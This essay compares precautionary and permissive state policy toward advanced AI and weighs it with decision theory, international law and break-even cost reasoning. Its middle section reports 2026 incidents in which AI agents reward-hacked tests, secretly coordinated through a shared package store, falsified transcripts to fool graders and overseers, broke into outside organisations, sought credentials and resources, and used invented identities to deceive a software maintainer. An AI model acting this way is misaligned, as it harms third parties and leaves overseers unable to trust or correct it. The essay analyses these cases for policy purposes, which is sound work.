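# Precautionary and permissive state policy toward advanced AI that may pursue unintended goals

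## The choice between precaution and permission

States that host or use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can choose between two broad kinds of policy. A precautionary policy restricts a technology, or attaches conditions to it, before anyone has proven it dangerous. A permissive policy allows development and use by default and addresses harms after they appear. Governments have faced the same choice over medicines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. AI adds the difficulty that highly capable systems sometimes pursue goals that neither their makers nor their users intended.

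A government might learn that a new model, close to release, occasionally worked around its instructions in its developer's own tests. Nobody could say how often the model would do this outside the laboratory, and experts' guesses about the possible damage might range from a few broken databases to a catastrophe. The government could forbid the release, allow it under conditions, or allow it and step in if something went wrong. If officials put off the decision, the release would go ahead anyway.

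A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to act over many steps with little supervision. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, if a manager asks an agent to bring the company's error count down to zero, the agent might delete the error log, which would meet the target but leave the company worse off.

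Misalignment need not end in disaster, because people who keep control of a misaligned system can change its course and limit the damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably correct, contain or stop a system. It ranks losing control of a misaligned system as the worst outcome. A permissive policy relies on correcting problems after they occur, so it is weakest where loss of control is a real possibility.

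### What each principle asks for

The *precautionary principle* developed in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, reports that precaution differs from prevention in that prevention manages risks people already understand, while precaution manages risks while people wait for better science. There is little agreement beyond this distinction, and the economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions and singles out three, ordered from least to most strict.

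The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992. Governments agreed not to treat scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This commits a state to less than people often suppose, because it rules out only one excuse for delay, applies only to serious or irreversible threats and cost-effective measures, and leaves open who has to prove what.

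The strong form comes from the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998. The statement left out costs, dropped the condition that the harm be serious or irreversible, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. For AI, this means the developer has to show that a model is safe, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. The strictest version in Kaivanto's ranking forbids an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this requires 100% certainty, a higher standard than criminal courts use, and it is hard to see how the maker of any general-purpose model could meet it.

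The strong form can work when the standard of proof is attainable. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, gives the example of medicines. Before a company may sell a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it to show that the drug is acceptably safe, first in laboratory tests and then in supervised trials on people. Monitoring continues after approval because trials cannot reveal every effect. Regulators have long accepted the methods that drug trials use to detect harm to patients, but no equally settled test exists for misalignment. A state that copied the drug model would have to say what a developer must show to pass. Legislators in Hawaii have nonetheless considered an AI bill that shifts the burden of proof, which Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*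 attacks as a sure way to kill a new technology.

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argue against precaution and for the *innovation principle* in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They hold that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, and that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits". In their view, government should therefore encourage innovation and add targeted rules only where market forces, existing law and the courts are not enough.

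*Permissionless innovation* is a closely related idea, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer has done most to popularise the phrase. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he asks the state to treat innovation as "innocent until proven guilty". Injured people could still sue, agencies could still recall products, and consumer-protection law would still apply. His main argument is that engineers learn how a system fails by using it, so a rule that forbids its use also stops them from learning. He adds that officials write precautionary rules against the harms they can imagine, and the actual harms may be different.

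Kaivanto calls ITIF's position a mirror image of the strictest precaution. That seems too harsh, since Castro and McLaughlin accept case-by-case regulation and think precaution is right for nuclear power. His more general point is more convincing. The weak forms of both principles are compatible because each requires the state to consider the harm of being wrong in either direction. The extreme forms conflict because each treats one kind of loss as so bad that nothing could justify risking it. Decision theorists express this with the *continuity axiom*, which says that, given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, there is some gamble between the best and the worst that a person would value exactly as much as getting the middle outcome for certain. A person who treats the worst outcome as infinitely bad refuses every such gamble, even if new evidence lowers the probability of disaster from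 one in ten to one in a billion.

### Two ways to be wrong

A state deciding under uncertainty can err by restricting something safe (a *false alarm*) or by permitting something dangerous (a *missed hazard*). Kaivanto calls these type I and type II errors, as statisticians do.

| | The model is in fact dangerous | The model is in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restricts it** | The state averts the harm and pays for the restriction | False alarm: society loses the benefits for nothing |
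| **The state allows it** | Missed hazard: the harm occurs | Society gets the benefits |

With evidence of a given quality, a state can reduce missed hazards only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator reviews a hundred models, five of them dangerous, and that the available tests can't perfectly distinguish these from the safe ones. A strict regulator stops thirty models, including all five dangerous ones, raising 25 false alarms and missing no hazards. A lenient regulator stops six models, three of them dangerous, raising three false alarms and missing two hazards. The strict policy prevents two missed hazards but adds 22 false alarms, so it is better only if a missed hazard does more than eleven times as much damage as a false alarm. Better tests would reduce both errors, which is why the rule for when to wait and monitor depends heavily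 on what the tests can detect.

Advocates of permission say that governments neglect false alarms because their victims are invisible. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, in the 1980s. It also cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional road deaths and a 25% delay leads to 112,400. These are the advocates' own figures, and the column's case for driverless cars depends on the hope that they will cut traffic deaths by up to 90%. The misoprostol estimate concerns a drug that deserved approval, so a fair verdict on the FDA would also have to count the deaths that the same caution prevented with drugs that did not. Still, the basic point is sound, because a death caused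 by holding back a good treatment matters as much as a death caused by a bad one.

In the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science was less firm than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador explained why small island states would not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues quote him because they see AI the same way. If the harm is losing the ability to respond, proof of it comes too late to be useful.

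Psychology does not settle which error people neglect more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suspects that supporters of precaution focus on what a technology may take away and discount the benefits it would bring, according to a post by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. The post attributes the opposite bias to opponents of regulation, who give more weight to immediate profits than to distant, abstract dangers.

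### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein's best-known criticism is logical. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he wrote that the strong principle "threatens to be paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". On this argument, the principle forbids releasing a powerful model until somebody proves the release safe, because it may harm people. But blocking the model may also harm people, for example by delaying a medical discovery, and nobody can prove that blocking it is safe, so the principle forbids the ban as well. A supporter can avoid this result only by considering the risks of the technology and ignoring the risks of the restriction, and the principle gives no reason for doing so.

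The objection defeats strong precaution as a universal rule, but it is weaker against a narrower rule that Sunstein himself proposed. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" applies to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases, as Druzin and colleagues stress, he favoured a large margin of safety and did not insist on evidence that the harm was probable. The narrower rule avoids the paralysis when restrictions cause only ordinary losses, as most do, because a society can recover from a delayed product launch but not from human extinction. If restraint itself could lead to catastrophe, for example because a more reckless state then builds the technology first, policymakers must again compare catastrophic risks on both sides.

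Prominent defenders of permission accept some version of this exception. ITIF makes it for nuclear power, and Thierer would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". A small chance of irreversible loss of control qualifies if the "or" means that any one of these conditions is enough, but not if the harm must also be highly probable. Thierer adds that critics need to prove the risk with a proper cost-benefit analysis, which points towards the stricter reading, although he also calls precaution the right default for autonomous weapons.

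The disagreement is largely about whether advanced AI systems are in fact more like nuclear power or ride-sharing apps. In 2019 Castro and McLaughlin were sure they belonged with the apps. They called Elon Musk's warnings about AI "nonsense" and quoted a robotics executive who compared the chance of building a hostile machine intelligence to that of accidentally building a space station out of Lego. The *Communications* column likewise described self-directing AI as far away. Both judgements concern systems much weaker than today's agents, so they are now weak evidence about frontier models. They may still be right about most other uses of AI.

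### Whether states have a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They argue first that precaution has become a general principle of international law, spreading from the environment to public health and hazardous technology, and second that it requires action rather than merely excusing it. For the second claim, they rely on the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held in 2011 that a state's duty of care applies even where the science is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

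The third step relies on the right to life. Under human rights treaties, a state must protect people within its jurisdiction from foreseeable threats to life, and the UN Human Rights Committee reads this duty as covering dangers that are neither imminent nor certain. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a human being. It also matters little that private companies build most frontier models. Although the treaties do not bind companies directly, they require the state to supervise them through rules on the licensing, operation and security of dangerous activities.

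The argument is respectable but far from settled, as the article's own footnotes show. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. The European Court of Human Rights requires a "real and immediate risk" to life in policing cases. The Human Rights Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution concerns environmental harm, so a court would still have to accept the analogy to AI. A more modest reading, that precaution permits a state to restrict a product based on a qualified and respected minority scientific opinion, has better support. WTO judges accepted this in a dispute over asbestos. This reading would help a government defend strict AI rules against a trade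 complaint, but it would not compel a reluctant government to adopt any.

Opponents of regulation typically appeal to *cost-benefit analysis*, which weighs a measure's benefits against its costs. They say regulation fails this test because AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while the extinction risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, and that *cost-effectiveness analysis* is a way to find the cheapest means of reaching a given aim. Suppose a testing regime costing $1 billion and a moratorium costing $50 billion would reduce a risk by the same amount. A state using cost-effectiveness analysis would choose the testing regime. If it used cost-benefit analysis, it would also have to decide whether the reduction is worth $1 billion, and may reject both.

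Kaivanto instead interprets "cost-effective" in the declaration as requiring that benefits exceed costs, partly because cost-effectiveness analysis rests on odd assumptions. One is that people will pay the same amount for each further unit of safety however much they already have. The lawyers' reading is more natural, but somebody still has to decide how much risk reduction to aim for, which is hard to do without some view of what the reduction is worth.

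### A scale, and more than one setting

Precaution and permission are the ends of a scale. ITIF grades precautionary policies in three steps: outright bans, a requirement to prove safety before use, and permission under strict rules. Castro and McLaughlin drew up this list to argue against such policies, but it describes the stricter half of the scale well enough. The more permissive half runs from targeted rules for particular harms, through reliance on courts and general consumer law, to almost no intervention. A common dividing line is whether a system needs approval before release. The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House’s AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* (2020) defines permissionless innovation as innovation without such approval.

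Some scholars doubt that stricter precaution must slow innovation. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025) defend the European Union's AI Act, which matches duties to the level of risk, as an answer to the *Collingridge dilemma*. The dilemma is that a state can still steer a technology early on, when it cannot foresee the effects, but has trouble changing anything once the effects are visible. They argue that good rules give companies legal certainty and win customers' trust. That is plausible for a bank buying a credit-scoring tool, but less clearly so for a laboratory that has to halt a training run.

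A state can be strict about training frontier models and lenient about everyday uses of AI. Most of the policies that ITIF criticizes, such as bans on delivery robots, driverless cars and facial recognition, have nothing to do with frontier training. A state could reject them all and still require developers to pass safety tests before training a more capable model. That requirement would not affect the software that ITIF praises for reading lung biopsies.

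AEI's report favours regulating specific applications case by case over general rules for the technology, because a large language model can serve almost any purpose. This makes sense for many harms, since a wrong answer matters more in a hospital than in a game, but it suits misalignment poorly. A model carries an unintended goal acquired in training into every application, and an agent can do damage inside the developer's own network before there is any application to regulate. The split policy also has a weakness, because many everyday products run on frontier models and a delay at the frontier eventually reaches them. But current models stay available during a halt to training the next one, so users lose only the improvement in the meantime.

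## How advanced AI systems cause harm nobody intended

Whether a state can safely wait for harm before acting depends on how the harm arises. For each kind of unintended behaviour, a government needs to know whether warning signs come first, whether people can reverse the damage, and whether anyone outside the AI company can observe the behaviour.

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin et al., 2023) sorts AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural harms. An accident happens when the system fails to work as intended, and misuse happens when its operator wants to cause harm. A structural harm can arise even when the system works and the operator means well, for example when automation puts people out of work. Misalignment mostly causes accidents, although a slow loss of control has more in common with structural harm.

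Many of the best-documented cases come from July 2026. While OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets.

### Exploiting a flawed measure of success

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so an agent can earn a high score in a way the developer did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own account of the July attack, gives the example of an agent in an old boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

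More capable models find more elaborate hacks. One OpenAI agent was asked to recreate a software package. It found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned whether this was allowed, but it went ahead anyway. OpenAI later found that a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack had reinforced complex cheating of this kind, which became more common during the run.

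Reward hacking is most dangerous when agents do work that people cannot easily check. For instance, an agent that helps test the safety of other models could produce convincing results without doing the tests. Developers usually have warning, because researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade and it leaves traces in training records. Developers can also usually reverse it by repairing the scoring and retraining the model. Outsiders see little of it, because the training records stay inside the company.

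### Learning the wrong goal from good examples

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its training is scored accurately. Training covers a limited set of cases, and several goals may lead to the same behaviour in all of them. Suppose an agent learns to book business trips in an office where the manager approves every request. It might learn to respect the manager's decision or to treat approval as a formality, and nobody can tell which until the manager first rejects a request.

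Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The company trains some agents to delegate work to one another, and it believes this training carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone, which then looked for hidden ways to collaborate. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to protect models against *prompt injection*, the planting of hidden instructions in material that an AI system reads.

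This form gives the least warning, because the model behaves correctly in every case the developer thought to check. At worst, a widely used model could work well for months, then meet a new situation in which all its copies act on the wrong goal at once. The developer could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Investigators need access to the training process to find the cause. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants outside researchers to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

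### Exceeding the scope of a task

An agent exceeds its scope when it pursues its assigned task by means nobody authorised. Agents are more likely to do this when a task is difficult. In ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July attack, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed while planning together. The agents rarely gave up, and their methods became riskier as they put in more effort.

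The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were about to cross a limit. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might lead to a solution. A second hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others decided the activity was unethical and left. A regulator who watched only a few runs could therefore have seen either good or bad behaviour.

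California's attorney general worries about attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An agent could cause such harm without aiming to, for example by breaking into a hospital's network in pursuit of some other goal. Some of the harm would be permanent, because a victim can replace stolen passwords but cannot make leaked data private again. People can get warning by reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it had not switched monitoring on for these tests. The victim may then be the only outsider able to notice. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

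### Deceiving overseers

A system that pursues its goal persistently may falsify a record if an honest one would lead to failure or correction. The July agents had worked out how to obtain their flags by cheating, but they assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports successful falsifications in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts studied. That figure applies to agents already involved in the message board, so it does not indicate how often models deceive in general.

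The falsifications were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that most were trying to fool the grading program. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a transcript that misleads a program will also mislead a person who trusts it.

OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, first in the bare test setting and then with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. The public setting could cut the behaviour more than a hundredfold, so a rate measured in one setting may be very wrong for another. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also say that models may behave differently in tests than in use, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*,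 a report from the research organisation RAND.

In the worst case, a dangerous model passes its safety tests and people give it more freedom based on false evidence. Successful deception also hides the warning signs that other kinds of misbehaviour would give, and outside investigators may miss it too because they work from the same transcripts as the company. The more decisions people base on the false record before someone discovers the deception, the harder the damage is to repair.

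### Seeking resources and resisting shutdown

More computing power and wider access help a system achieve almost any goal, and it cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off. Theorists call gaining resources and avoiding shutdown *instrumental goals* because they serve whatever the system is ultimately trying to do. Matteucci and colleagues argue that the danger grows when a system acts as an agent, plans far ahead and understands where power lies. They also describe a feedback loop in which a system that seeks power gains capabilities, greater capability improves its model of the world, and a better model helps it find more ways to gain power. They concede that nobody can yet measure these traits directly. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT low to medium, largely because it did not act as an agent, a reason that no longer holds for models that work on a task for days.

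There is some evidence that AI systems seek resources. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections to outside computers. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access rights for the group. The evidence that AI systems resist shutdown is weaker. Matteucci and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic's observation that models stated a preference not to be shut down, which is far from trying to prevent a shutdown.

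METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. A small deployment can be reversed once somebody finds it, but one that had spread to many computers might not be reversible. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects it.

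Clumsy early attempts by AI systems to pursue unintended goals would give warning, but mostly to the developer. METR saw as much as it did because the four companies allowed it to. Each company could have left the project without public notice and could remove private information about itself from the published report.

### Many agents acting together

OpenAI meant to isolate the July agents from one another. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board, and about 1,200 eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others volunteered to end their own runs early, at the risk of failing, so that the group could learn how the grader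 worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

Cooperation was useful because so many agents faced the same obstacle. It spread easily because agents adopted one another's goals without checking who had authority to set those goals. But the agents were far from unified, and some ignored requests to pause and blocked the work of others.

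Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He made the forecast while arguing for slower AI development.

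Groups of agents are difficult to monitor because each agent may do only a small, apparently harmless part of a plan. The July message board contained plenty of warning signs, but outsiders could not read it because it was inside OpenAI's own systems. Stopping the agents ends their activity but does not remove what they have left elsewhere for later agents to find.

### Gradual loss of control

Human control of an AI system can also weaken gradually, without an attack or escape. People hand it a task to save effort, check the results less often as they come to trust it, and eventually lose the ability to do the work themselves. Each step may be reasonable. Hindustan Times mentions both sudden incidents and this slower process, in which performance drifts and human monitoring weakens.

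The July investigation shows how the dependence on AI starts. The agents' transcripts were so long and numerous that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They disclosed this and treated the results with caution, but an organisation that routinely worked this way might not do either.

At worst, people would keep the formal right to overrule their AI systems but no longer know when to use it, or be unable to manage without the systems. There is no clear signal when this happens, and it becomes harder to reverse the longer the dependence lasts. Outsiders can observe this change more easily than events inside a laboratory, because it takes place across banks, hospitals and government offices, but they may misread it. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and the US homeland security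 secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

### The July attack and its aftermath

OpenAI had signs of trouble two months before the attack. Agents in training left their first messages for one another on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. When heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package store on 4 July, the leaders who handled the problem either did not know about the agents' message board or did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the store, which accidentally erased the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by the end of 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these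 among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

About 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were trying mainly to learn how the ExploitGym grader worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator rights over a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. The company says the events did not affect its customers' data or its services. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because the real grader never checked how they had obtained their flags.

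OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and extended its monitoring. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control.

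The independent investigation has limits too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess the company's safeguards or planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

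OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

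| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
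| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Researchers who study *test awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, usually worry that a model will behave well because it has recognised the test. Mythos 5 instead behaved badly because it mistook the real world for a test. It treated the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. In both cases, the model's behaviour depends on a belief that its overseers cannot directly control.

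Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped on its own, but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The rate was low, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but those runs still led to three break-ins. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and notified the organisations four days later. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. By September it had disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a person's private information on an outside system after trying and failing to abort.

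### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behaviour while comparing two simulated computer networks. It tested seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs, with internet access enabled and the developers' misuse filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The shares of runs affected, about 21% and 3%, come from small samples, and a single agent took most of the actions during one long effort.

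That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. According to Scientific American, AISI regards this as its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

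AISI noticed the activity through unusual network traffic and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, but in others it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agent believed the people it was deceiving were part of the exercise.

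### Australia, and what outsiders can see

Less is known about the case involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia began a forensic investigation. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Outsiders cannot judge how serious either case is until investigators publish their findings.

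The total number of incidents is similarly uncertain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Such counts mix trivial events with serious ones, and they rise when people search harder for incidents. Governments also depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic chose not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model.

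### The dispute over what the incidents show

Sceptics attribute these incidents to ordinary mistakes in computer security. Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. Its models got in through weak passwords and similar openings that a human intruder could also have used. Molige (2026), in *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, likewise treats the incidents as lessons for cybersecurity. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report on the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". All of the incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards missing or switched off, and the known damage was small.

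Much of this is right, and it is a reason not to treat the incidents as evidence about the chatbots people use every day. But misconfiguration explains some cases much better than others. Anthropic's models used access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to break out of an environment the company had tried to seal. AISI had left internet access open on purpose, but that does not explain why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger. A lack of malice is also not evidence against misalignment, because misalignment does not require malice.

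The role of human error also offers little reassurance, because companies will keep making mistakes while their agents get better at exploiting them. The harm was small partly because of luck. In several of AISI's cases, the outcome depended on someone being alert, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. An investigator of the July attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot", even though it sells AI agents and so has a strong incentive to play the event down.

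### From incidents to catastrophe

A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control much as Druzin and colleagues do. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days in July. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about such risks, calls this a significant loss of control and thinks similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

OpenAI regained control, however, once it understood what was happening. A catastrophe would probably require agents that could survive discovery, keep running on computers their developer does not own, and do damage faster than people could repair it. None of the incidents involved agents like this. The July agents worked remarkably hard to pass a test, and most of their activity stopped when their runs ended. Nothing in the published records suggests that they had a goal of harming people or keeping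 power for its own sake.

The incidents show that AI systems already have several abilities a catastrophe would draw on, including breaking out of a closed environment, falsifying records and coordinating hundreds of agents. It is unclear from the incidents how much further capabilities would have to advance, because researchers do not agree on where the danger begins. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such a threshold, a company or government can see the signs and still not act, as OpenAI did between May and July.

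## What reducing the risk is worth

A government can judge a precaution without settling how close the danger is. It can work out how likely a disaster would have to be for the precaution to repay its cost, and then ask whether the real probability is plausibly higher. Let *K* be the cost of the precaution, *p* the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, and *e* the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution pays if

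*e* × *p* × *L* > *K*

The left side is the loss the precaution prevents on average. Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the *break-even probability*, above which the precaution is worth its cost:

break-even probability = *K* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose a testing regime costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The regime breaks even if the chance of disaster without it is 1 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.4%. Officials who put the chance at 2% and officials who put it at 20% can agree on the regime. If the regime removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 20% and they would have to settle their disagreement.

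### What the four quantities leave out

A value for *p* alone doesn't specify the period or the conditions it applies to. A 10% chance of disaster within ten years is more alarming than a 10% chance by 2100, and some estimates apply only if someone has already built an AI system more capable than people.

*L* depends on whose losses count. A sum of money and present lives leaves out people not yet born and survivors who have to live under systems they can't correct. The strictest form of precaution in effect sets *L* at infinity, which reduces the break-even probability to zero, so any precaution that has an effect counts as worthwhile.

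The share *e* is usually the hardest to estimate. A rule that developers evade removes no risk, and one that drives development to a more reckless country could increase it. The shares for different measures also can't simply be added. If two independent measures would each halve the risk, adopting both removes 75% of it, so the second is worth half as much as the first. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a survey from early 2025 in which 24 American experts rated eleven categories of measures over three rounds. The experts were not very optimistic that most were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical as the rounds went on. Although they didn't estimate *e* directly, their views on feasibility are relevant to it, because a measure that no legislature will pass has an *e* of zero.

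*K* includes the cost of compliance, the benefits that people lose or receive late, and any catastrophic risk that restraint itself creates. Its size in practice is a separate question. The test treats the decision as final, although a state may learn more by waiting. It also leaves out the dislike of risk that leads people to pay more for insurance than they lose on average.

A company that applies the same test to its own model will get a different answer than a government would. The company collects much of the profit from a release but can lose no more than it owns, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A state therefore cannot leave the calculation to developers, even honest ones.

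### The price of a 1% risk

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This sum is called the *value of a statistical life*, and US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they write safety rules.

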